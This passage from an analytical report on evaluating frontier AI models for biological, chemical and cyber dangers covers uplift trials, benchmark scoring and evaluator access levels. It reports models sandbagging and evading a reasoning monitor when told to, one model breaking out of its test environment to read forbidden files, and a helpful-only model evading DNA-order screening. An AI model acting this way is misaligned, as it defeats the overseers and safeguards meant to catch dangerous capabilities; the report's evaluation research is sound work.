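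Those expert scores are low partly because the tasks require programming as well as biology. Between 9 and 13 people attempted each task. The benchmark also includes some physical evidence. In three experiments, o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a robot, a human assistant loaded them and passed back any error messages, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly every time. Good instructions may be enough when a machine does the handling. This gives some support to the idea that the bottleneck in the Active Site trial was turning on-screen instructions into lab work.

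Laboratory work can fail because of small errors in handling or observation that a written answer never reveals. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show how a technique is done. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models helped less, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

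Novices may also be poor at drawing out a model's full abilities and at noticing its mistakes. In the computer-based study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory study, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, though those who used the models more did no better on the cell culture task.

A third possibility is that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks. They looked at one task that begins with a choice of materials and method, which can be made entirely on a computer. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the model group had chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, so poor lab technique appeared to be the main obstacle. But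 the notebooks showed that many had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was up to 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful, so 41% could overstate how well the others would have done with better advice. The finding still changes how to read the trial, because wrong advice can disappear with the next model release, while a shortage of manual skill would fade slowly, if at all, as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

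Jia, Bostock and Mak, also at SecureBio, go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they and several colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The trial partly supports this argument, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But almost nobody in either group finished the core workflow, which counts against it.

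The gap between the two kinds of study is probably real, but it is probably smaller now than in 2025. Measuring any narrowing would require a new laboratory trial.

### Results for the models of late 2026

The newest model in the Active Site trial, Claude Opus 4.1, became available in the trial's final week. Most published evidence on models released since mid-2026 comes from benchmarks and expert probing.

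OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of these evaluations. The company used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge to judge whether the model could help novices make known threats, and compared each score with a threshold based on expert performance. It published two versions of each score, one counting refusals as wrong answers and the other counting them as right to give an upper bound on what the model might know.

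| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the tacit knowledge test, Astra scored 17 points below the threshold under one counting rule and 10 points above it under the other. OpenAI used the higher figures, concluded that the model had passed three of the four thresholds, and treated it as able to help novices. OpenAI called this a precaution that further laboratory studies might overturn.

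SecureBio also tested Astra but used another scoring rule, which excluded refused questions. Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test, between OpenAI's two scores. The choice of rule makes no practical difference for a model that scores this far above the experts, but it would matter a great deal for one near a threshold.

The evidence about novel weapons is thinner. OpenAI used four tests, three of them based on unpublished data, in which the model predicts the results of protein and virus experiments. Astra scored below the thresholds on all four. But OpenAI set these thresholds provisionally, through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also describes the tasks as proxies that are less threatening than the design work they represent. Anthropic again judged, "with some uncertainty", that its newer model, Mythos 5.1, was below the threshold for novel weapons.

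The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Many participants in the 2025 trial lacked accurate guidance. A novice who has it might still fail, because even participants with a workable plan failed more often than not.

Chemical evaluations rest on less evidence than biological ones. OpenAI prioritizes biology and uses the biological results as indicators for its combined biological and chemical category. This is a weak measure of chemical capability, since skill at troubleshooting a virology experiment doesn't obviously predict skill at making a toxic chemical. Chemistry benchmarks such as DualChem can directly measure chemical knowledge, but not chemical uplift.

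### What makes a result more trustworthy

Without an expert baseline, a model's score of 56% on a virology test could be alarming or trivial. The 36 virologists who took SecureBio's test averaged 22.1%, which shows that the questions are hard and that the model is far ahead of the experts. But baselines can be unreliable when they rest on few experts or few answers. The one for unpublished protocols came from 12 scientists, so the 80th percentile that OpenAI used as a threshold depends on the best two or three of them. On a test of very rare biological knowledge, the only expert to beat GPT-5.5 had answered two questions.

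Averaging ten runs smooths out the variation in a model's answers to the same question, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other questions on the same subject. If the 322 virology questions are a sample of all those SecureBio might have asked, the standard error on GPT-5.5's score is up to about 2.8 points by a rough calculation, rather than 0.3. The choice of tasks can change a result even more. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the published performance of a set of biological AI tools when it tried to rebuild them from scientific papers. In the later comparison with Astra, which covered six tasks, the same model recovered 69%.

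A capable model can look harmless because of weak elicitation, as GPT-4 Turbo did in cybersecurity, or because it refuses tasks. GPT-5.5 refused so many tasks in one protein-design test that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. It also sometimes said it was refusing and then gave part of the answer, which an automatic scorer could count as a refusal or as an answer. Testing a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse, removes most of this ambiguity but requires deeper access.

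Unpublished, held-out questions guard against a model having already seen the answers, but the test itself can still contain clues. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test after finding that some interim versions of Astra had worked out from the name of a software variable how many of the five candidates were correct. Astra itself scored zero on that test, so the leak didn't affect the final judgement, but someone had to read the transcripts to discover it. OpenAI dropped another test because its answer key came from an older AI model's predictions rather than an experiment. A good score might have meant only that Astra had learned to copy the older model's mistakes.

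A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when evaluators pushed it to evade monitoring.

Outsiders can judge most of these points only if the evaluator reports them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has six groups of criteria:

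- the threat that the test relates to, and which results would establish or rule out a dangerous capability
- how many questions there are, who wrote them and how the scoring works
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation methods
- average or maximum scores, with the number of runs and the margin of error
- the human baseline, or a reason for not having one
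- how the results led to the conclusion, including what would have proved it wrong, how long the evaluators had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements

The last group is the most demanding. A developer that states in advance which result would change its mind can't easily move the threshold afterwards. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the report.

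STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly while describing a poor evaluation, although the description would at least make the flaws visible. It focuses on benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance for uplift trials. Active Site's trial shows how full reporting can help with these. The researchers published their analysis code and statistical plan and kept detailed logs, and the later reanalysis of the transcripts and notebooks corrected an important part of the original account.

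### What each method demands

The methods differ much more in time and staff than in money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, while SecureBio's virology test cost an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. An organisation can spread a benchmark's cost by reusing it on every new model, but often not for long, because models now beat most new benchmarks within months.

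| Method | Staff and time | Laboratory | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Specialists to write and check questions, and experts for a baseline; each run is then quick | None | OpenAI, Anthropic, SecureBio; CAISSI with Scale AI for chemistry |
| Benchmark of tasks with software tools | Biologists who can program; 175 hours of expert baselines for ABC-Bench | Only to check results physically | SecureBio, with Active Site on ABC-Bench; several developers |
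| Expert red-teaming | For GPT-5.5, three PhD scientists and about 22 hours of conversation | None | SecureBio, Anthropic |
| Computer-based uplift trial | 57 novices and up to 13 hours per task in the 2026 study | None | Scale AI with SecureBio; Anthropic, with contractors |
| Laboratory uplift trial | 153 novices over eight weeks; four staff for more than a year | Fully equipped, with safety training and ethics approval | Active Site |

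These evaluations required very different amounts of human effort. Active Site's participants attended 37 sessions on average and worked more than 22,000 hours in total. SecureBio completed its benchmarks and expert conversations during one week of access to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The expert baselines for ABC-Bench were cheap by comparison, with payments of roughly $7,000 at $200 per person per task.

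Scaling up the laboratory trial would be expensive but not prohibitive. Testing the 500 people needed to detect a doubling would cost about $6.2 million at the same average cost per participant. The actual total would probably be lower, because the cost of designing the tasks doesn't grow with the number of participants. According to the METR post, skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, are a bigger obstacle than money.

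No developer could run such a trial on each release without slowing down considerably, because developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way. The post proposes running laboratory trials about every six months, perhaps covering several models at once, and using benchmarks for each release in between. The trials would show whether people are still interpreting the benchmark results correctly.

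This works only if the developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. It doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because a trial that finishes six months after release comes too late to prevent harm. For those models, the developer has to wait for the slow evidence before release or extrapolate from trials of earlier models of similar ability.

A small, overlapping group of people has run these evaluations. Active Site's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The Forum and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. SecureBio wrote several of the main benchmarks, runs them for OpenAI before release, and helped reanalyse the trial. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has used a different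 outside evaluator, LatchBio, to complement its internal biology tests.

Hong and colleagues describe other hands-on laboratory studies as rare, and either short or limited to ten people or fewer. The METR post suggests that AI companies could pool money for more of these studies, or that government AI safety institutes could run them. It also warns that trials of expert teams working on novel weapons will be much harder to run than trials of novices. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when nobody has done the work before, and the research itself could be dangerous.

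## How much access to the model an evaluator needs

The Active Site trial was one of the most realistic experiments in the field, yet the researchers needed little from the AI companies beyond the leading models with their safety classifiers switched off. They didn't retrain the models or look inside them, so their access was among the shallowest. This counts against the argument's second premise, that more reliable evaluation depends on deeper access than an ordinary user has.

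Switching off the classifiers gives an evaluator more access than the public gets, and some evaluations need much more. How much they need depends more on what the evaluator wants to find out, and on what people will be able to do with the model once they have it, than on how serious the domain is.

### Model, information and time

People use "access" to mean several things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to work with both.

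An evaluator can have one of three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. This level also includes access to helpful-only versions (which lack the training that makes a model refuse), the model's raw reasoning, and the option of turning filters off. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the evaluator chooses, and see some internal numbers, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can read and change everything inside the model, including its activations, which are the numbers its layers pass to one another as it works.

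Information covers the training data, how the developer set up the released system, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. It can change what a score means. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model turns 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one task, though, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different published one that it remembered. OpenAI, which could see what the model had done, warned that the results might be inflated. An outsider with only the score could easily have overestimated the model.

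The time evaluators get with a model ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. With a few days, they mostly run tests they already have. With more time, they can write new tests for that model, fix the ones that break, and run them again.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels. The last column of the table summarises the errors that each level's methods mainly address.

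| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Errors it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with a helpful-only version, raw reasoning and filters that the evaluator can turn off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, a statement about internal results, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Misses caused by refusals |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on chosen data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds deployment settings and a detailed account of the developer's methods | At least 20 business days | Misses caused by weak elicitation; random error in both directions |
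| AL3 | Adds full access to activations and filters, and fine-tuning towards any objective | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Misses caused by hidden abilities; mistakes in the developer's own testing |

AL1 gives evaluators more than its label of "minimal information" suggests. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators at this level lack the time to rerun tests, yet they also specify at least 20 business days, several times what some evaluators have received.

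### Why prompting can miss a capability

The claim that black-box access is not enough goes back to the 2024 paper *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so their results depend on which prompting techniques they happen to use. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. Casper also co-wrote the 2026 taxonomy, so that paper develops the claim more than it independently confirms it.

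A simple model shows what deeper access could be worth. Suppose each attempt has a probability q of finding a way to bring out a dangerous capability, and attempts are independent. After n attempts, the chance of having missed it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 in 1,000, an evaluator who makes 500 attempts misses the capability about 61% of the time. If fine-tuning raised q to 1 in 100, the same 500 attempts would miss it 0.7% of the time, just under the 0.8% limit from the earlier example.

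The evaluator could reach a 0.8% miss rate without deeper access by making about 4,800 attempts. Extra time and staff can therefore replace deeper access, unless q is zero for prompting, in which case no number of attempts is enough. A team also tends to repeat its own ideas, so its attempts aren't independent and the true miss rate would be higher than the formula implies. The users of a popular model have this problem less, because there are many of them, they think differently, and they can keep trying for months.

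Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer unable to offer a long evaluation might partly make up for it with richer information or deeper access. But fine-tuning and work on a model's internals take time, so three days of deep access may be of little use.

### Helpful-only versions

When a model refuses a question, an evaluator can't tell whether it could have answered correctly. Astra's result on the tacit knowledge test fell above or below the expert threshold depending on the counting rule. Its published scores are equivalent to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals or partial answers. Leaving out those 16 would put Astra above the threshold, at 86%, but it belongs there only if it could have answered at least 10 of them correctly. An evaluator with access to a helpful-only version could test this directly.

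SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the score. This is reasonable when a model refuses only a few questions, but it works badly when the model refuses many, because the ones it answers may be the easy ones. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's test on human pathogens and beat GPT-5.5 on the rest, but we can infer very little from that about which model knows more.

Removing refusals affects results most on openly dangerous tasks. SecureBio tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could evade the screening of DNA orders, and the version OpenAI planned to launch refused outright. SecureBio reported that the helpful-only version set a record on the test and, in most attempts, evaded a commercial screening algorithm by a known but inconvenient method. An evaluator who tested only the launch version would have learned nothing about this ability.

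On less obviously dangerous tasks the difference nearly disappears. OpenAI ran its new tests of biological prediction on both versions of Astra:

| Test | Standard version | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Mutations in evolving bacterial viruses and plasmids (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

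The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on one, and neither version came close to a threshold. Removing refusals seems to reveal existing ability without adding any, so it matters a great deal for some tests and hardly at all for others in the same domain.

To test whether safeguards work, an evaluator needs the safeguarded model rather than a helpful-only version. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the filters switched off, so it could not draw a clear conclusion about how well the released model would refuse. For Astra, OpenAI supplied both helpful-only and safeguarded versions, and the safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse.

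### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning goes further, because it can strengthen an ability the model only partly has. An evaluator might train a model on examples of solved laboratory problems and then test it on new ones. If an attacker could do the same, a test without fine-tuning would understate the danger. OpenAI lists fine-tuning among techniques that might bring out more capability than its own tests of Astra did.

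Charnock and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning a model or working on its internals exposed behaviour that prompting had missed. These were mostly models that anyone can download, and they give no figure for the gain on a test of dangerous capability. It is plausible that fine-tuning the strongest closed models would also reveal more than prompting does, but it is hard to say how much more.

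In the best-measured example of weak elicitation, the first evaluators lacked skill or effort more than access. GPT-4 Turbo's performance at exploiting software flaws later rose sharply with no change to the model and no access to its internals. A developer may therefore get a worse evaluation by giving a mediocre team deep access than by giving an excellent team a month with a helpful-only version.

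Fine-tuning also needs examples of the ability the evaluator is looking for. Barnett and Thiergart discuss this limit for models that deliberately hide their abilities. Training can force a model to show a skill that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known security flaws, but nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of. The same problem affects tests for novel biological weapons, since the designs don't yet exist. Where examples do exist, collecting them creates a dataset that would help an attacker if it leaked.

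### Looking inside the model

Word probabilities are the mildest form of internal access. Their main use is to reduce random error. On a test with N questions and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is roughly

[Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / K] / N

where p is the model's chance of getting a given question right. The first term comes from the choice of questions, and the second from the luck of individual runs. An evaluator who can read p directly doesn't need to estimate it from repeated runs, so the second term vanishes.

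Access to the probabilities a model assigns to its answers adds very little for a test that is cheap to repeat. After SecureBio had run the virology test ten times, random variation between runs caused much less error than the choice of questions. Probabilities would help more with tasks that are too expensive to repeat. Even then, evaluators would still need several runs, because current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the probability of the final answer depends on that reasoning.

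The case for access to activations is stronger, because a model might underperform on purpose. Until recently, reading a model's reasoning was a fairly good way to detect this. OpenAI tested it by instructing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Both models' scores fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

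Astra was following instructions, and it did not hide its reasoning when OpenAI only told it that someone was watching, so the experiment is not evidence that the model chooses to underperform. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it did. This makes raw reasoning, a central part of AL1, less useful than it was for the previous model.

A model's internal activations might fill the gap. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which activations helped to reveal deliberate underperformance, again in openly available models. As of January 2026, they had found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model. Developers can study the internals of their own models, as Anthropic did when it assessed Mythos 5.1. An outside evaluator who wants the same access can make a good case that the alternative is getting weaker, but can't yet show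 that the method works on the models that matter most.

### Why the domain doesn't settle the depth

All of this can apply to a single domain. For example, an evaluator might want to know three things about a contagious pathogen, the gravest case in the earlier ranking.

An uplift trial, which tests whether a model helps novices, needs shallow access to the model for a long time, a combination that the three access levels don't describe well. Participants type questions and read answers, so the evaluator needs a version that doesn't refuse, but activations would add nothing to the comparison between the groups. The evaluator also needs to keep using the same model throughout the trial. Developers released newer models while Active Site's trial was still running, and anyone who wanted to repeat it later would need the old versions to remain available.

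To find the most that the same model could do for a skilled and well-funded team, an evaluator probably needs to be able to fine-tune it. Such a team might build its own tools, and it would also train the model if it could steal it or fine-tune it through the developer's service. Results from a helpful-only version alone could therefore be falsely reassuring.

An evaluator testing whether the filters will stop an attacker needs the filters switched on, and ideally can see which filter blocked each request. This calls for grey-box access to the safeguards but not to the model.

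Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates or models that pose little risk, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for larger jumps, for releases that depend on the evaluation's result, or where technical tools make white-box access safe. By this standard, one model can deserve different levels in different domains. Astra's cyber abilities rose sharply, and it was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level in that domain. Its progress in biology was uneven. It scored 65.9% on SecureBio's human pathogen test, against 66.5% for its predecessor, and 0.528 against 0.529 on a test of predicting how well a virus shell assembles, though it did better on some longer tasks. A developer with limited staff could reasonably give cyber evaluators deeper access than biology evaluators for that release, even though the worst case in biology is more severe.

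The access users will have also matters, and it is no longer the same for everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. The public gets the stricter version, while organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity research can apply for the other. An evaluation of the public version alone would miss what a dishonest applicant could do with the less strict one.

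### Models that anyone can download

The case for giving evaluators deep access before release is clearest when a developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that fine-tuning such a model costs little, and that users can weaken its safeguards even by accident, while adapting it to a harmless purpose. Standard tests often fail to detect the change.

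If people can modify a model, the evaluator has to judge every model they could make from it with the data, tools and computing power they can get, including tools that nobody has invented yet. A helpful-only version shows what the model does when it stops refusing, but not what it could learn. To find that out, evaluators have to train the model themselves, with at least as much skill and money as the attackers they are worried about.

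Once a model's weights are released, anyone can fine-tune it and inspect its activations, so outsiders can evaluate a Chinese model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro without asking its developer. But outsiders depend on the developer's cooperation before release, when a bad result could still prevent it. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a release is safe, so one company can publish, with minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

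A few closed models raise a milder version of the problem. Their developers let customers fine-tune them through a controlled service, but can monitor what customers train the model to do and withdraw the service if something goes wrong. Evaluators should also be able to fine-tune these models.

Deep access is worth the effort when a downloadable model is close enough to a threshold that further training could plausibly push it over. An evaluator doesn't need weeks of fine-tuning to judge a small model that fails even the easy tests.

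### What outside evaluators received

Charnock and colleagues took most of their examples from 2025, when Apollo Research (a London evaluation group) and UK AISI had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. Evaluators' access in 2026 was better in some ways and more erratic in others.

| Model | Outside evaluator | Access before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two versions with filters off but refusal training in place, from 2 to 9 April |
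| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | SecureBio | Several versions, one of them helpful-only, with filters off |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | Standard and helpful-only versions with filters off, and two safeguarded configurations |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private red-teaming organisations | A test service that showed where in the safeguards a request was blocked |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Enough for four short evaluations of how easily people can monitor the model, in limited time |
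| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Several evaluators | Versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both |
| Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI | None |

Access has improved in the kind of model evaluators can use. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio had to test a version that still refused some requests, and 23% of attempts at the screening test ended in a full or partial refusal. By June it had a helpful-only version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, while SecureBio kept control of its methods.

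The time evaluators get has improved much less, if at all. The testing window for GPT-5.5 contained six weekdays, under a third of what AL1 requires. UK AISI could not complete its longer, task-based evaluations of Astra. Evaluators may also be granted access that doesn't work reliably. UK AISI found that the service it was using often failed to provide summaries of Astra's reasoning, with up to 80% missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

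An evaluator can also lose access from one release to the next. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the *Financial Times*, Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI but gave access to similar American organisations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that UK AISI had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, even though that model was released only to selected US organisations. The two models pose similar biological and cyber risks, so neither the domain nor the level of risk explains the change. Whether a government can insist on access depends on its legal powers, which differ by country.

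Evaluators without an access arrangement are far worse off. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 as ordinary customers. The model refused some of their prompts, and the system sent others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Readers of an evaluation report often can't tell what access the evaluators had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how well they disclosed the evaluators' access and resources, from 0 for no disclosure to 2 for a full account. Thirteen reports scored 0, seven scored 1, and none scored 2. SecureBio's reports on the 2026 models would presumably score higher, because they state the filters, versions and, in one case, the dates.

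An evaluator with too little access also has to decide what to conclude. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this as a dilemma for anyone who rates developers. If the assessor makes a best guess, a developer with something to hide gains by withholding access, but if the assessor marks the developer down, the developer can reply that the assessor doesn't know what is going on. The second problem arose for AI Lab Watch, a site that rated Google poorly on security because the company disclosed little. Some Google DeepMind staff then said they found the ratings less credible. For tests of dangerous capability, the decision rule from earlier partly resolves the dilemma. A clean result from a test with poor access should hardly lower the estimated chance of danger, so the evaluator can report it as weak evidence without accusing the developer of anything.

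### Security and staff time

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. A helpful-only model would also help a dishonest evaluator with a cyberattack. Someone who learns how a filter works may learn how to get around it. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and access to activations and gradients (which show how each internal number affects the output) can let someone reconstruct parts of the model. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Supervising access takes staff, and a longer evaluation can delay a release or leave evaluators testing a version the developer has since changed.

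As models become more capable, an evaluator who asks for the most dangerous version of a model also has to show that it can contain the model during testing. One of Anthropic's outside testers saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. According to eWeek, a separate incident connected with UK AISI's testing caused no real-world harm, but Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls afterward.

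The main remedy is a controlled interface, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers and lets evaluators send requests to fine-tune the model or read selected internal numbers. The developer can limit each person to the functions they need, log what they do, and close the accounts on an agreed date. This protects well against theft of the weights but less well against misuse, because a harmful answer from a helpful-only model is just as harmful when it comes through an interface. Developers therefore also rely on contracts, vetting and monitoring.

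For the most sensitive material, evaluators can read documents or run tests under supervision in a room on the developer's premises. Banks and medicines regulators use similar arrangements. This is a simple way to prevent leaks, but it takes up the developer's staff time and lets the developer watch the evaluators' work closely.

That last point matters because an evaluator's unpublished questions lose much of their value once a developer has seen them. Some testers withheld their private questions because Fable 5's terms allowed Anthropic to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, could protect both the model and the questions. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the questions, both check the program that will run, and only the agreed result comes out. CAISSI's agreement with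 OpenMined covers methods meant to protect both sides. Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. For example, current enclaves require all parties to be online at once.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that existing safeguards are enough to make AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers. This seems right for a controlled fine-tuning service with a small number of vetted users. It is less obvious for word probabilities, which add little to many tests and reveal information about the model. A developer could sensibly grant fine-tuning access but withhold word probabilities.

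### The EU Code and AEF-1

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice helps developers comply with the EU AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the Code doesn't say exactly what that means for a given model. It allows for three standards: "best practice", which model providers generally accept; "the state of the art", which goes beyond that; and "more innovative" methods, which go further still. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

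The match is based partly on the Code's text, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and, where suitable, requires developers to provide the system prompt, training data and past test results. Other parts are inferred from the Code's rules on monitoring after release, which require developers to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their reasoning. Charnock and colleagues argue that the same access is proportionate before release because the security risks are similar, though a developer's lawyers might disagree.

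The match with "the state of the art" is looser. The examples of grey-box access to the model come from separate occasions in 2022 and 2023, when a company allowed fine-tuning, changes to sampling or a view of word probabilities. The paper identifies no evaluation that had all of AL2. It also cautions that following best practice, or even the state of the art, doesn't necessarily satisfy the Code.

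More fundamentally, two of the three standards depend on what developers and researchers already do. If no developer lets outsiders fine-tune its models, fine-tuning can't be best practice, however dangerous the models become. The decision rule instead sets the maximum miss rate according to the harm. A standard based on current practice will meet that limit only if current practice happens to be good enough. SecureBio had six weekdays with GPT-5.5, which suggests that current practice falls short even of the Code's own figure.

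AEF-1, a 2025 standard for external evaluations, bases the access an evaluator needs on the purpose of the test. Its minimum operating conditions include "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends giving evaluators, where relevant, the system prompt, information about the training process and data, the developer's existing test results, and known weaknesses. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose guidelines SecureBio aims to follow, recommends fine-tuning access when users will be able to fine-tune the model.

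Under this wording, a novice trial could qualify with a helpful-only version of the model, but a test of a downloadable model would require fine-tuning. The word "sufficient" is the weak point, because the developer controls the access and has an interest in calling it sufficient. An evaluator who disagrees can decline the work or publish the limitation, but either step may make the developer less likely to invite them back.

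## Domain expertise, classified information and secure facilities

An evaluator needs knowledge of the weapon to recognise a dangerous answer, and may lack it even with a helpful-only model, a month for testing and every document the developer owns. People usually call this knowledge "domain expertise", but they also use the phrase for several other abilities, which different organisations hold.

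### Four kinds of expertise

An evaluator who understands the weapon or pathogen can judge which steps are hard, which mistakes would ruin an attempt and whether a model's advice would work. University virologists and chemists, biosecurity organisations such as SecureBio, and government laboratories all have much of this knowledge. Government laboratories have most of the important knowledge about nuclear weapons.

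Elicitation is a separate skill from domain expertise. A virologist may know what a good answer looks like without knowing how to get one from a model. Zhang and colleagues found in their computer-based study that novices have the same difficulty. Developers have the most practice with their own models, though outside groups that test many models can become just as good at elicitation.

Knowledge of real attackers covers who is trying to cause harm, what skills and materials they have, and how they would use a model. Intelligence agencies collect some of this knowledge secretly, and developers get some from user activity records. University scientists normally have access to neither source.

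The last ability is running a dangerous test safely. Depending on the test, this might require a laboratory with trained safety staff, a computer network disconnected from the internet, or a room approved for discussing classified information.

Thurnherr and colleagues list knowledge of the risk and knowledge of evaluation methods as separate criteria for choosing who develops an evaluation. They also point out that public and private bodies can build expertise in a field over time if they have the resources. An organisation can hire specialists in virology or elicitation, but hiring them won't give it a security clearance or access to another company's usage records. A would-be evaluator can therefore overcome a lack of scientific knowledge more easily than a lack of legal permission or of data that somebody else owns.

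### How much is secret in each domain

Governments classify much more of the knowledge needed for evaluations in some domains than in others. The table gives a rough comparison, based on Thurnherr and colleagues' examples and the cases discussed below.

| Domain | What evaluators can learn openly | What is secret or hard to obtain | Who can write useful tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Reactor physics, nuclear medicine, energy policy | Much of weapon design | Government laboratories, working with a developer |
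| Biological | Published methods and laboratory troubleshooting | Some data on engineered pathogens; intelligence on state programmes | Universities, biosecurity organisations and developers; governments for the most advanced weapons |
| Chemical | Regulated substances and ordinary laboratory methods | Intelligence on state programmes; probably much practical experience of large-scale production and dispersal | Private chemists, with government advice on what to ask |
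| Cyber | Most attack techniques and published software flaws | Unpublished flaws; the tools and targets of intelligence agencies | Security firms, developers and public bodies |

Some employees of private companies can get security clearances. But Thurnherr and colleagues say the private sector would struggle to develop evaluations on a large scale with classified material, and could not do so with the most sensitive material in some areas of national security. The details vary by country.

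### Nuclear tests of Claude

Nuclear weapons are the strongest case for a government evaluator. A private tester who asks a model about a detail of bomb design often can't tell whether the answer is right, because the correct answer is secret. Even a precise question can reveal which detail matters. And if the model answered correctly, the tester would have a dangerous secret and possibly no secure place to store it.

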